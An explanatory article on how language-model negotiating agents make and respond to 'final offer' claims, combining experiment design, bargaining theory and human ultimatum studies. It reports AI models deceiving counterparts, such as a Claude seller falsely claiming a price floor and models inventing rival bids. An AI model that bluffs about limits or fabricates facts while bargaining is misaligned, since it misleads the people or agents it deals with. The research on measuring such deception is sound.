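# How language-model negotiating agents make and respond to "final offer" claims

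## Final-offer claims and how model bargaining is tested

A final-offer claim is a negotiator's unenforced statement that they will not or cannot move from a stated position. Suppose a seller whose cost is 40 tells a buyer who values the item at 60, and who does not know the seller's cost, that 55 is the last price. A buyer who believes the claim pays 55 rather than go without the item, while a buyer who doubts it offers 48 and waits for a response. The seller makes money from the claim whenever the buyer believes it, whether or not it is true.

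The seller's reservation price, the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal, is 40 in this exchange, and the buyer's is 60. The gap of 20 between them is the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At 55, the seller gets 15 and the buyer gets 5. If they cannot agree, the negotiation ends in an impasse and neither gets any of the surplus. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal, which here is worth nothing to either side. A better outside option shifts the reservation price. If a shop down the road sold the same item for 52, the buyer would have no reason to pay more than 52, the surplus would fall to 12, and a seller who held to 55 would lose the sale.

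Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, used these two values in NegotiationArena, an early platform on which large language models (programs such as GPT-4 or Claude that learn from text and produce text) bargain with each other. Researchers can test whether models make false final-offer claims and whether they keep to the claims they make. They can also test whether a model that receives such a claim discounts it, giving it only the weight that the speaker's incentives and the known facts justify, or defers and concedes more than those justify. Economic theory favours heavy discounting, because a seller with almost any cost would gladly write the same sentence. Few experiments test a final-offer claim on its own. Most of the evidence concerns similar tactics, so the differences between those tactics and a final-offer claim matter.

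### Five things that studies often mix

| | In the 40/60 sale | True or false? | Can the buyer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-offer claim | "55 is my last price." | Either. It is true if the seller would let the sale fail before moving. | Only by refusing and seeing whether the seller moves |
| Feigned constraint | "It cost me 53 to make." | False; the cost is 40. | Only with evidence of the cost |
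| Claimed outside option | "Someone else will give me 54." | Either | Sometimes, from a market price or a written bid |
| Forceful or pleading tone | "Stop wasting my time." | Neither | There is no fact to check |
| Binding final offer | The rules let the seller name one price, and the buyer can only accept it or leave. | Neither; it is a rule of the game. | Yes, by reading the rules |

The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart, and the difference often depends on one verb. A seller with a cost of 40 who writes "I can't go below 55" has made a false claim about a limit. "I won't go below 55" describes a plan, so the seller's costs don't contradict it. It becomes false only if the seller later goes lower, and if the buyer accepts at once, nobody learns whether the seller would have.

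*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) includes a transcript in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 bargained over a loaf of bread. The seller's reservation price was $1.32 and the buyer's was $2.64. In the fourth round the selling model wrote that it could not go below $2.30, and the loaf sold at that price, which gave the seller about 74% of the surplus. The statement is a final-offer claim, and it is also a feigned constraint because the seller's true floor was almost a dollar lower. In its private note for the same turn, the model described the $2.30 as a way to signal that a deal was close and mentioned no limit.

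Claimed outside options are easier to count, since the experimenter knows which alternatives the instructions provided. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in negotiations over the sale of a house. In free-text negotiations, o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and the human negotiators 3%. These figures are only indirect evidence about final-offer claims, because a negotiator can cite an invented rival bid as a reason for refusing to move and still concede in the next message.

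A test can also mix the effect of tone with the effect of a false claim. One NegotiationArena prompt told a model to fake desperation and beg. A model that follows it pleads and quite possibly also invents hardship, so the resulting price cannot show whether the other side responded to the pleading or to the false claim.

A turn limit can also make a final-offer claim binding. In the 40/60 game, the seller moves first and the two sides alternate for at most ten turns. If the seller writes "55 is my last price" at turn three, the seller can still lower the price later. At turn nine the same claim is true, because the buyer has one reply left and the seller has none. Bianchi and colleagues show this with a three-turn game over the division of a sum of money, in which the player with the second-to-last turn effectively gives the ultimatum. A study that counts "last price" sentences without recording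 the turn will therefore mix bluffs with accurate descriptions of the rules.

### How an experiment runs

The experimenter first gives each model private instructions that state its role, describe the item and set its reservation price. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), for instance, the seller's card states a private cost and the buyer's card a private value, and the prompt adds that knowing one's own figure gives no information about the other side's. Miceli-Barone and colleagues vary how much each model knows about the other's reservation price. In one condition both models know both prices, in two others only one side does, and in the last each side knows only the range from which the experimenters drew the other's price. These differences determine whether a model can check the other side's claimed floor. A buyer told that the seller's limit is $1.32 can see that "I can't go below $2.30"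 is false.

Instructions may also contain advice that affects how often models make hard claims. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give every model a list of expert strategies that includes pressure tactics, shrinking concessions to signal a limit, and firm exits. A model that writes "this is as far as I go" under that prompt is partly following that advice. Miceli-Barone and colleagues supply only the rules of the game and a short persona, such as a budget-conscious shopper. Rates of firm language from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable, and neither shows how often models would use such language without the prompt's influence.

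Under alternating offers, one side names a price and the other accepts, refuses or counters. Under simultaneous offers, both sides submit a price in each round without seeing the other's, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. The bread sale used simultaneous offers, so a price of exactly $2.30 means that the buyer bid $2.30 in that same round, before it could read the seller's false claim about its floor. The claim therefore cannot have produced the price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that preliminary runs with alternating offers looked similar on the whole, but only a reply made after a claim can show the claim's effect.

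Most set-ups let the models send free text alongside numerical offers. This makes offers harder to identify because, as Bergemann and colleagues note, a price mentioned in open dialogue may be a binding offer, a suggestion or a remark about the market. Their models therefore use one command to make formal offers, another to send messages and a third to quit. A seller can send the message "55 is my last price" and then offer 52 on its next turn, and the software will accept both. Because messages and offers are separate, researchers can compare them to see exactly when the seller abandoned its claim.

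Researchers can also test whether language affects the outcome by removing free text from the negotiation. Shah and colleagues ran their house sale in free text and again with numbers only. The seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's $235,000, and each model bargained with a copy of itself (self-play). No model's median price differed by more than $500 between the two formats. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining with alternating formal offers, likewise reports that its main patterns persisted without free text. Hard claims may still have an effect. The models in the house sale were small, and two of the four had a median price at the seller's floor in both formats, so tough claims by the buyer could not have lowered that median further.

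Every set-up ends the talks after a fixed number of rounds, usually between six and ten. Some also let a party leave early, so a model that has announced a last price can walk away if the other side refuses it. Many experiments also ask for private reasoning, which the software hides from the other side. Bianchi and colleagues have each model write its reasons in a labelled field, and Bergemann and colleagues ask for a "Thought" block before each set of commands. These notes are the nearest thing to direct evidence of a bluff. For example, a seller might write "start at 55, settle near 50" in private and "55 is final" in public. But the model produces the notes on request, and a note that mentions no plan to concede does not prove that there was none.

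### What the studies measure

The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. A high rate is often good, but some experiments include cases in which the seller's reservation price is above the buyer's, as it is in about 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generate. In these cases, any agreement leaves at least one side worse off than no deal, so refusing to concede is the right response.

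A second measure, the share of surplus, is the fraction of the available gain that each side gets. If the seller's reservation price is *s*, the buyer's is *b* and they trade at price *p*, the seller's share is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). In the sale with reservation prices of 40 and 60, a price of 55 gives the seller 15/20, or 75%. The average share depends on how the researcher treats impasses. Averaging over completed deals measures how good the terms were. To measure the tactic's overall value, the average has to include every negotiation, with each impasse counted as zero.

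*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the overall share as the deal rate multiplied by the share in completed deals. Its results show that both factors matter. When a deal was possible, GLM-5.1 took 72.1% of the surplus in the deals it closed, compared with 69.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. But it closed 95.1% of feasible deals, compared with Claude's 99.3%, and its overall share was slightly lower (68.6% against 69.4%), a difference within the margin of error. Deal rates alone would have hidden much larger gaps in surplus share. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed in 99.9% of feasible cases but kept only about 52% of the surplus.

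The same arithmetic applies to a final-offer claim. Suppose a seller can settle at 50 for certain and gain 10. Insisting on 55 brings a gain of 15 if the buyer gives in and nothing otherwise, so the seller does better on average only if more than two-thirds of buyers give in.

A win rate can hide this entirely. Bianchi and colleagues count a win when one side ends up with more than the other, and they exclude ties, including negotiations that end with no exchange. If a seller insists on a price of 55 in ten negotiations and five buyers walk away, the seller has a win rate of 100% and an average gain of 7.5. A seller who agrees to 49 all ten times has an average gain of 9 but a win rate of zero, because the buyer gains more each time. Something similar happened on their platform, where a model told to insult its opponent won 82% of the decisive games over a sum of $100 but received about $49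 on average, much the same as without the instruction. A win rate is therefore nearly useless for judging any tactic that risks an impasse, including a final-offer claim, unless it is reported with the average gain over all games.

Honesty is harder to score because it requires reading the transcripts, usually with another language model as the judge (an LLM judge). Miceli-Barone and colleagues give their judge both sides' true reservation prices and ask it to score honesty from 0 (outright lies about the price limit) to 4 (helpful even against the party's own interest), with 2 for a party that withholds information but does not mislead. A matching scale for credulity runs from ignoring everything the other side writes to trusting it fully. Each score covers a whole conversation, so a low honesty score may reflect a false claim about a last price or an invented remark about the cost of flour.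 The researchers add that words such as "lying" are metaphors here and imply nothing about a model's intentions.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation exercises from business-school courses, uses an LLM judge to list individual lies. The judge's instructions cover invented constraints ("my boss said no"), false budgets and false outside options, but exempt vague phrases such as "budget is tight" and don't mention final-offer claims. "I can't go below 55" would probably count as a false limit, while "55 is my last price" might or might not be counted. Judges also disagree a great deal about how many lies there are. Agreement across eight LLM judges was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. GPT-5, the judge chosen for the study, correlated at 0.755 with two human readers, while two of the eight judges scored below 0.22. The human readers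 correlated at only 0.64 with each other. Lie rates from such a judge support broad comparisons between models, but they don't measure how often any model bluffed about a last price.

None of these measures identifies deference either. A buyer who pays 55 after reading "last price" may have given way to the claim or may have planned to pay that much all along. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to hold the offers fixed and change only the words. Zhang and colleagues come close to this with a scripted counterpart. A formula sets its prices, and a language model then expresses each decision in words that can sound conciliatory or pressing but don't change the decision. In some versions of the script, however, the wording can reflect the counterpart's real stance, so a model that responds to it may be interpreting useful evidence correctly.

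## Theory: what an unsupported claim of finality should be worth

A buyer who reads "55 is my last price" has to weigh the chance that the claim is true against the cost of finding out. In the 40/60 sale, accepting 55 brings the buyer a gain of 5. Suppose the buyer offers 50 instead. If the seller is bluffing and would take 50 rather than lose the sale, the buyer gains 10. If the seller truly cannot move, there is no deal and the buyer gains nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the seller truly cannot move. Countering is the better choice when

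(1 − *q*)(60 − 50) > 60 − 55,

which holds when *q* is below 0.5.

Whether to counter also depends on the size of the counter-offer. For a buyer with reservation price *v* facing a claimed final price *p*, a counter of *c* has a higher expected value than accepting when *q* is below (*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*). A counter of 52 saves the buyer only 3, so it is worth trying only if *q* is below 0.375. A counter of 45 raises the threshold to 0.67 if a bluffing seller would accept it, but a bluffing seller is less likely to accept a lower counter.

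Delay lowers the threshold. If another round reduces the buyer's payoff by *d*, whether through fees, lost time or a spoiling product, countering at 50 is better than accepting only when *q* is below 0.5 − *d*/10. The threshold falls to 0.4 when *d* is 1 and to 0.2 when *d* is 3. When *d* is 5, the buyer should accept even if the claim is certainly a bluff.

This calculation assumes that a refused counter ends the talks. Often it doesn't, and the buyer can still pay 55 a turn later. Countering then brings 10 from a bluffer and 5 from a bound seller, minus the cost of delay, *d*, in either case. This is better than accepting immediately whenever *q* is below 1 − *d*/5. With a delay cost of 1, the threshold is 0.8. With no delay cost, the buyer should counter unless the claim is certain to be true. Many experiments with language models are closer to this last case, because several turns remain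 and there is no penalty for waiting. In those experiments, immediately accepting an early "final offer" is hard to justify unless the seller might walk out.

### How often the claim is true

The buyer cannot observe *q*, but can work it out from how sellers behave. Let π be the share of sellers who are truly bound at 55, and let *b* be the share of the other, flexible sellers who make the claim anyway. If every bound seller makes the claim, Bayes' rule gives

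*q* = π/(π + (1 − π)*b*).

Take 100 sellers, of whom 20 are bound, so that π is 0.2.

| Share of flexible sellers who bluff (*b*) | True claims | False claims | *q* | Better reply if a refused counter ends the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 0.71 | Accept 55 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 0.33 | Counter at 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | Counter at 50 |

Once just a quarter of the flexible sellers falsely call an offer final, the buyer has no reason to prefer accepting it.

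The formula also shows that conceding after a claim can be rational. If 60 of the 100 sellers were bound and every flexible seller bluffed, *q* would be 0.6 and the buyer should pay 55. But the buyer would have put the chance at 0.6 before the claim too, and should have paid 55 without it. Since the claim had no effect on the decision, the buyer isn't showing deference.

Bound sellers might not always make the claim either. If only a share *a* of them do, *q* becomes π*a*/(π*a* + (1 − π)*b*), and the claim is informative only to the extent that *a* and *b* differ. A prompt that recommends firm language to every selling model pushes both towards 1, which makes final-offer claims common and uninformative. If models rarely state false limits, *b* is low, and a buyer who knows this is right to take their claims seriously.

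### Why bluffing removes the information

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative, as an example in Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) shows. A worker knows her own ability, and an employer must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. She has reason to tell the truth if able workers prefer the demanding job and less able workers prefer the easy one. But if all workers prefer the demanding job, they all claim to be able and the employer learns nothing.

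Whatever their costs, all sellers would like the buyer to believe that 55 is the lowest price they will accept. Consider a flexible seller who would otherwise settle at 50 and gain 10. If the buyer believes the bluff, the seller gains 15. If the buyer counters at 50, the seller accepts and still gains 10, so the seller loses nothing by bluffing.

If few flexible sellers bluff at first, buyers accept 55, which gives more sellers a reason to bluff. When *b* passes 0.25, buyers do better by countering, but this doesn't push *b* back down because caught bluffers lose nothing. As long as a few trusting buyers remain, every flexible seller does better on average by bluffing, so *b* rises to 1. At that point *q* equals π, the buyer's belief before the talks began, so the claim has given the buyer no information.

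Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. The speaker's words are unrelated to the facts, the listener ignores them, and neither would gain by doing anything else. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, observe that a listener can always ignore the sender and choose the best action based on prior knowledge alone. Unsupported talk should therefore not leave a careful buyer worse off, on average, than reading only the numbers.

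Strictly, *b* doesn't have to reach 1. If no buyer believes the claim, a flexible seller is indifferent between bluffing and staying silent, so *b* could remain at 0.5. The claim would then be slightly informative, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.33, but the buyer should counter at either value. The safer conclusion is that when bluffing is free, the claim should not change what the buyer does, even if it slightly changes what the buyer believes.

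A penalty for caught bluffers changes this. Suppose that a seller who calls 55 final and then sells for less loses an additional amount *k*, perhaps through a fee or lost future business. Let *x* be the probability that buyers accept the claim. A flexible seller who bluffs expects 15*x* + (10 − *k*)(1 − *x*), compared with a certain 10 for admitting that the price can move. These are equal when

*x* = *k*/(5 + *k*).

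Buyers will accept some claims and test others only if both replies are equally good, which requires *q* to be 0.5 and therefore *b* to be 0.25. They accept half of the claims when the penalty is 5, a sixth when it is 1, and none when there is no penalty. Any positive penalty makes the claim informative, because three-quarters of the flexible sellers no longer make it. But even at a penalty of 5, buyers test half of the bound sellers, whose claims are true. If a refused counter ends the talks, those sales fail even though both sides could have gained.

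In most experiments with language models, *k* is close to zero. The models meet only once or start each game with no memory of earlier ones, so being caught bluffing doesn't hurt a model's reputation after the conversation ends. There may be a small penalty within the conversation, since a buyer who has seen one "last price" fall to 52 has little reason to believe the next.

### How a claim can earn belief

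Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asks how a buyer could persuade a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. Schelling's answer is to "make it true". The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would still gain $4,000 by buying at $16,000, but at any higher price the forfeit would exceed his gain, so he would rather not buy. The bet lowers his reservation price to $16,000, and once the seller sees the bet, the seller's best reply is to accept that price.

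The bet works because the buyer cannot undo it and the seller can see it. Schelling finds the same two features in other arrangements. A board might authorise an agent to pay $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for months. A union that bargains with many employers might make any retreat so public that it would weaken the union with all the others. A loud declaration can be enough by itself if the speaker would suffer an intolerable loss of reputation by going back on it and the other side knows this. This case is the closest to a final-offer claim, but it requires an audience that sees both the original position and the final price, which private talks between two strangers lack.

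He also imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first bargainer to name a price with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If only some people honour the phrase, they can use it to commit themselves, while others who use firm language are merely bargaining. The value of the same words therefore depends on what the listener knows about the speaker.

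A language model that negotiates for someone resembles the agent with fixed instructions. Its prompt might forbid it to sell below 55, but the buyer cannot read the prompt, and a model with no such limit can also write "my instructions don't let me go below 55". A real limit therefore constrains the seller without convincing the buyer, and can lead to an impasse instead of a better price.

Software could in principle supply the missing proof. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer chip that keep outsiders from reading or altering the program inside. These environments also support remote attestation, a cryptographic check that lets another party confirm which program is running. The paper is mainly about agents that commit to forgetting information, but the same check could let a buyer confirm that a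 selling program rejects every price below 55. Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by observing timing and memory access, so the protection isn't perfect. A buyer would also need to know that the seller's owner could not replace the program and resume the talks.

Even a genuine commitment is risky. If a seller commits to a price of 55 while a buyer commits to 45, they lose a sale that both would have preferred to save. Schelling illustrates this with bargainers who commit by letter, each unaware that the other's letter is already in the post.

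Vincent Crawford modeled that danger formally in 1982. In his model, both sides decide at the same time whether to attempt commitment to a demand. Each then learns privately how much it would lose by backing down, and backs down only if that loss is small. If both hold firm, there is no deal. *On the Limits of Disagreement* (Dutta, 2010) takes up the same question of whether two rational bargainers can fail to agree when neither knows in advance if an attempted commitment will succeed.

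The 40/60 sale shows why both sides might take the risk. Suppose the seller can try to commit to 55 and the buyer to 45, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, and they settle at 50 if neither succeeds. Suppose also that backing down after a failed attempt carries no penalty. If only the buyer tries, the seller gets 5 when the buyer succeeds and 10 otherwise, an average of 8.5. If the seller tries too, the seller's average rises to 9.1, even though the seller gets nothing in the 9% of cases where both succeed. If the buyer doesn't try, trying raises the seller's average from 10 to 11.5. Both sides therefore try, and each averages 9.1, although each would get 10 if neither tried.

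A final-offer claim counts as an attempt at commitment in this model only if the speaker would lose something by retreating. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) likewise traces the ability to commit to what a party loses by conceding, and in its model the demands themselves determine how strong each commitment is.

### Talk that affects whether bargaining continues

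Cheap talk can also matter without any commitment, if the same statement helps the speaker in one way and hurts in another. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a two-stage game in which a buyer and a seller first say whether they are keen to trade and then make price offers. A party that says it isn't keen can expect a better price if they trade than one that says it is, but runs a greater risk that serious bargaining never begins.

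This risk leads different buyers to say different things. A buyer with a lot to gain from trade admits to being keen, because losing the deal would be worse than paying a little extra, while a buyer with little to gain cares more about the price and accepts the risk. Since each prefers to tell the truth, the messages are informative even though nobody can verify them.

The claims in their model are about eagerness to trade and come before any offers, so the result applies only indirectly to a final-offer claim made during haggling. It would apply if some buyers responded to "55 is final" by leaving at once to find another seller. A seller with a cost of 40 would lose up to 15 by driving such a buyer away, while a seller with a cost of 54 would lose only 1. The low-cost seller then has a reason to avoid the claim, and *b* falls below 1. If the buyer has no other seller to visit and makes a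 counteroffer instead, the low-cost seller no longer has that reason.

In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that sellers who listed items at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They interpret the round price as a signal that the seller will accept less to sell faster. Buyers can believe this signal of weakness because patient sellers don't want to send it and receive lower offers. A final-offer claim signals toughness instead, and buyers have no reason to believe it unless making it carries some similar disadvantage for the seller.

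Even useful cheap talk tends to be vague. *Strategic Inaccuracy in Bargaining* (Hidir, 2014) studies a buyer who describes her tastes before the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. More detail helps the seller offer a more suitable product, but also lets the seller charge more. The buyer therefore does best by revealing only roughly what she wants. By the same logic, a seller who can credibly say "my costs are fairly high" may still be unable to credibly say "my limit is exactly 55".

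### Imitating a seller who never moves

A seller can also persuade a buyer by repeatedly refusing to concede. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) assumes that each bargainer has some chance of being obstinate. An obstinate bargainer always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer at least that good and rejects everything else. Rational bargainers can imitate this behaviour, and the other side cannot immediately tell which type it is facing.

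When a demand first appears, the listener calculates the chance that the speaker is obstinate. This is the share of speakers who are obstinate and make the demand, divided by the share of all speakers who make it, which is the same form as the formula for *q*. If making the demand carries no penalty and every rational bargainer makes it, the listener learns nothing from the demand alone. The listener can learn from what happens next, because only rational bargainers ever give in.

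If *q* starts at 0.2 and a flexible seller rejects each counter-offer half the time, *q* rises to 0.33 after one rejection, 0.5 after two and 0.67 after three. A rejection is more convincing than a claim of finality because a flexible seller who rejects an offer loses time and perhaps the deal. In Abreu and Gul's model, even a small initial chance of obstinacy can grow this way until it dominates the bargaining.

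With obstinacy possible on both sides, the result is a war of attrition, a contest in which each party waits for the other to give in. Let α₁ and α₂ be the shares of surplus that the two sides demand, with a total above 1, and let *r*₂ be the rate at which the second party loses value by waiting. After the opening moment, the first party concedes at the rate

λ₁ = *r*₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1),

which makes the second party exactly indifferent between giving in and waiting. If the first party has probability *z*₁ of being obstinate, its reputation would take a time of −log(*z*₁)/λ₁ to reach certainty, provided that it made no concession at the start. The party that would take longer is the weaker one. To keep the two reputations level, it must sometimes give in immediately.

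In the 40/60 sale, suppose the seller demands 55 and the buyer 45, so that each wants 75% of the surplus, and both lose value at the same rate by waiting. If the seller has a 20% chance of being obstinate and the buyer a 5% chance, the buyer should give in at once 75% of the time. The buyer may do this even while believing that the seller is probably bluffing, because the buyer starts with a weaker reputation for obstinacy and a rational seller can therefore hold out longer.

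In the model, delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare on both sides. If the obstinate types also cover a wide enough range of demands, the split then depends on patience, and the less patient party gets less. This prediction is of little use for software agents that lose nothing by waiting, unless the experimenter penalizes delay.

*'Take it or Leave it' Offers* presents a related model in which negotiators can also threaten to leave the table unless the other side accepts. Because some obstinate negotiators would carry out the threat, rational ones can imitate them, and bargaining power shifts to the party that can influence the deadline. This threat is closer to a final-offer claim than a plain demand is, but it still depends on some negotiators being ready to leave. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that people in a laboratory do imitate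 obstinate types, broadly as Abreu and Gul predict. The corresponding question for language models is whether some of them refuse a profitable deal after calling their price final. If none do, a buyer who knows this has no reason to fear that the seller will leave.

### When the rules make the offer final

If the rules allow no further offers, a seller needs neither proof nor a reputation to make a final offer credible. A buyer with a reservation price of 60 gains 5 by accepting a binding final offer of 55 and nothing by rejecting it, so the buyer accepts. The same buyer should accept any price below 60. A seller who knows the buyer's reservation price can therefore ask for almost 60, although people often reject very unequal binding offers.

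A seller who doesn't know the buyer's value must balance price against the chance of a sale. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 70. A binding price of *p* sells with probability (70 − *p*)/30, so the seller's expected gain is (*p* − 40)(70 − *p*)/30. The maximum is 7.5, at a price of 55. A buyer with a value of 60 accepts that price, but a buyer with a value of 52 refuses it, even though both sides would have gained from a sale at 46.

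Backward induction solves longer negotiations by working backwards from the last offer. For example, if both sides know both reservation prices and each round of waiting reduces the value of a deal by a tenth, a seller who makes the last offer can ask for essentially 60, a gain of 20. In the round before, the buyer makes the offer. The seller could wait for a gain of 20, which is worth 18 in that round, so the buyer must offer 58. One round earlier, the buyer could wait for a gain of 2, now worth 1.80, so the seller asks for 58.20. One round before that, the buyer needs to offer only 56.38.

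The party with the last offer therefore has a great advantage near the end of the negotiation, but a smaller one in earlier rounds. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which has no last round, the party that makes the first offer would get about 53% of the surplus at the same discount rate.

If neither side loses anything by waiting, the advantage doesn't shrink at all. In the ten-turn game, where the seller's offer at turn nine is binding, a seller who knows the buyer's reservation price can wait until then and ask for almost 60. Suppose the seller writes "55 is my last price" at turn three. Nothing enforces the claim yet, but 55 is better for the buyer than the price a rational seller would demand at turn nine, so the buyer should accept. A researcher who recorded only the claim and the acceptance would wrongly conclude that the buyer had been fooled.

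### Three testable predictions

An uninformative claim of finality should not change how a buyer responds to an offer. An experimenter can test this by adding "this is final" to an offer of 55 and changing nothing else, but the buyer needs some basis for judging the seller. If the buyer is told that every seller sends this sentence regardless of the seller's cost, *b* is 1 and any extra acceptance is deference. If the buyer has good evidence that the seller rarely bluffs, some extra acceptance is justified. When *q* is 0.2 and a refused counter ends the talks, a buyer who accepts 55 gives up an expected gain of 8 for a certain gain of 5, so deference costs this buyer 3, or 15% of the surplus.

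A buyer should respond differently when a seller offers proof. If verified records show that the seller's cost is 54, *q* is close to 1 for any counter below 54, and a buyer who would have offered 50 should become more willing to pay 55. Records showing a cost of 41 should make the buyer less willing, however firm the seller's language. Missing proof can matter too, because of a standard result from disclosure theory that Schlegel and Sun recall: parties may have to reveal even unfavourable facts, since others will assume the worst if they stay silent. When sellers can show an invoice for free, a seller who claims a high cost and shows nothing deserves more doubt than one who has no way to prove it.

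An offer that really is final should also change the buyer's response, whether or not the seller says it is final. If the experimenter removes all later offers, a buyer who would have countered at 50 should now take 55. Adding "this is final" to an offer that the buyer already knows is binding should make no further difference. Controlled tests on language models can compare the effect of the claim alone with the effect of the rule change. A buyer that accepts 55 just as readily in both cases is treating an unenforced claim as if it were a rule of the game.

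## Human experiments: how people respond to threats and final offers

People often respond to claims that, under cheap-talk theory, they should ignore. Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player (the proposer) offers a share of a sum of money and the other (the responder) accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the proposer gets nothing, and the responder gets nothing or a small outside option. The rules make the proposer's offer final and binding. If the responder can first write "I'll refuse anything under $20", that message is only a final-offer claim, because the responder can still accept $15.

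*Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) used this game to study lies about private information and threats that a player would gain nothing by carrying out. Neither player knew everything about the other's position, and players could discover and punish lies. Both lies and threats changed players' offers and their responses to offers, in the short and long term. According to *Competition modulates buyers' reaction to sellers' cheap talk* (Onderstal, Shalvi and Soraperra, 2023), the other player made more attractive offers in the short term.

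A language model would defer to "final offer" claims as people do if it conceded about as much as a person in the same game, and under the same conditions.

### What happens to threats and exposed lies

*Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000), an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, paired 220 business students for four games. The proposers divided $27, $47, $25 and $13 in turn, and a responder who refused got an outside option of $2, $3, $5 or $1, depending on the game. Some responders knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, and some proposers knew only that the outside option was between $1 and $8.

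Before each offer, the responder could send one written message with a threat, a demand or a claim about the outside option. The proposer replied with an offer and a message, in which they could understate the sum. Suppose a responder in the $47 game threatened to refuse anything under $20 and the proposer offered $15. Carrying out the threat would cost the responder $12, because the outside option was $3.

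The strength of a responder's threats had almost no correlation with the share that the proposer offered (0.04). Responders who made stronger threats refused slightly more often (the correlation with acceptance was −0.16), which suggests that the threats were not entirely empty. These correlations use averages over all four games, so they can't show the effect of any one threat, and a low first offer might have provoked both the threats and the refusals. They are weak evidence against the later finding that threats influence offers, but they give some reason to doubt that a threat reliably brings in more money.

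Lies were fairly rare. Proposers misled the other side on 60 of 440 turns and responders on 61, although these totals include pairs in which the other side already knew the truth. Proposers told 48 outright lies about the sum, while responders more often exaggerated without giving a false figure. In the earlier calculation's terms, the share of speakers who bluff was well below 1, so a listener was not necessarily naive to give a stranger's claim some weight.

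After the second game, the experimenters told some of the students the true amounts, then unexpectedly announced two more games with the same partner. Responders accepted 36% of the next offers from exposed liars, compared with 79% from unexposed liars, although the exposed liars offered an average of 50% of the sum and the unexposed liars 45%.

These percentages come from only 11 exposed and 14 unexposed liars, and the test for whether exposure hurt liars more than honest proposers fell just short of the usual standard of significance. Still, the difference is large, and punishing the liars was expensive. Responders who learned of a lie earned an average of $6.45 in the next game, while those who had been deceived without learning of it earned $11.05. The responders who knew of the lie refused the money without expressing any more doubt in their messages than the others did.

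Exposed liars therefore faced a penalty for bluffing, but only because an experimenter revealed the truth. Most experiments with language models have no such penalty.

Other ultimatum experiments come closer to isolating the claim. In one by Rankin (2003), summarised by Onderstal and colleagues, the responder could state a minimum acceptable offer, which was not binding on either player. Offers were lower overall, and refusals more common, than when responders could not make requests, although larger requests went with larger offers. Comparing only large and small requests would have missed both of the overall differences.

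In *Lying about the price?* (Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2014), the proposer sent the message instead, stating the size of the offer, possibly falsely. The responder saw this statement clearly but the offer itself only imperfectly. Responders were more likely to accept when the stated amount was higher, even though proposers exaggerated. This is good evidence that people act on claims they have reason to doubt, but the claims were about the size of an offer, not whether it would change.

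### Why people refuse low offers and still believe claims

People sometimes refuse binding offers that are above their outside option, although a responder who cares only about money should accept them. In the $47 game that Boles and colleagues ran, the offers that responders refused averaged $12.67, almost $10 more than they got by refusing. Only six pairs failed to agree in that game, but nobody in them could have been building a reputation for later games, since the students still believed that this one was the last.

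Building a reputation in the first game doesn't seem to have raised responders' later earnings either. Responders who refused the first offer earned an average of $20.00 in the second game, compared with $22.63 for those who accepted it. Boles and colleagues attribute many of the refusals after a lie was discovered to retribution, and they conclude that emotions as well as profit affected people's decisions.

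A simple way to model such refusals is to assume that people dislike getting less than the other side. In the 40/60 sale, a price of 55 gives the buyer 5 and the seller 15. Suppose the buyer subtracts α for each unit by which the seller gains more. The price is then worth

5 − α(15 − 5) = 5 − 10α

to the buyer, who refuses a binding offer of 55 whenever α is above 0.5.

Now suppose the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, and the seller says "It cost me 53 to make." If the buyer believes this, the seller appears to gain only 2 from the sale. The buyer no longer feels the seller is getting the better deal, and accepts the same price of 55. The same concern for fairness can therefore lead a person to refuse a low offer when they know the facts, and to accept one because of a false claim when they don't.

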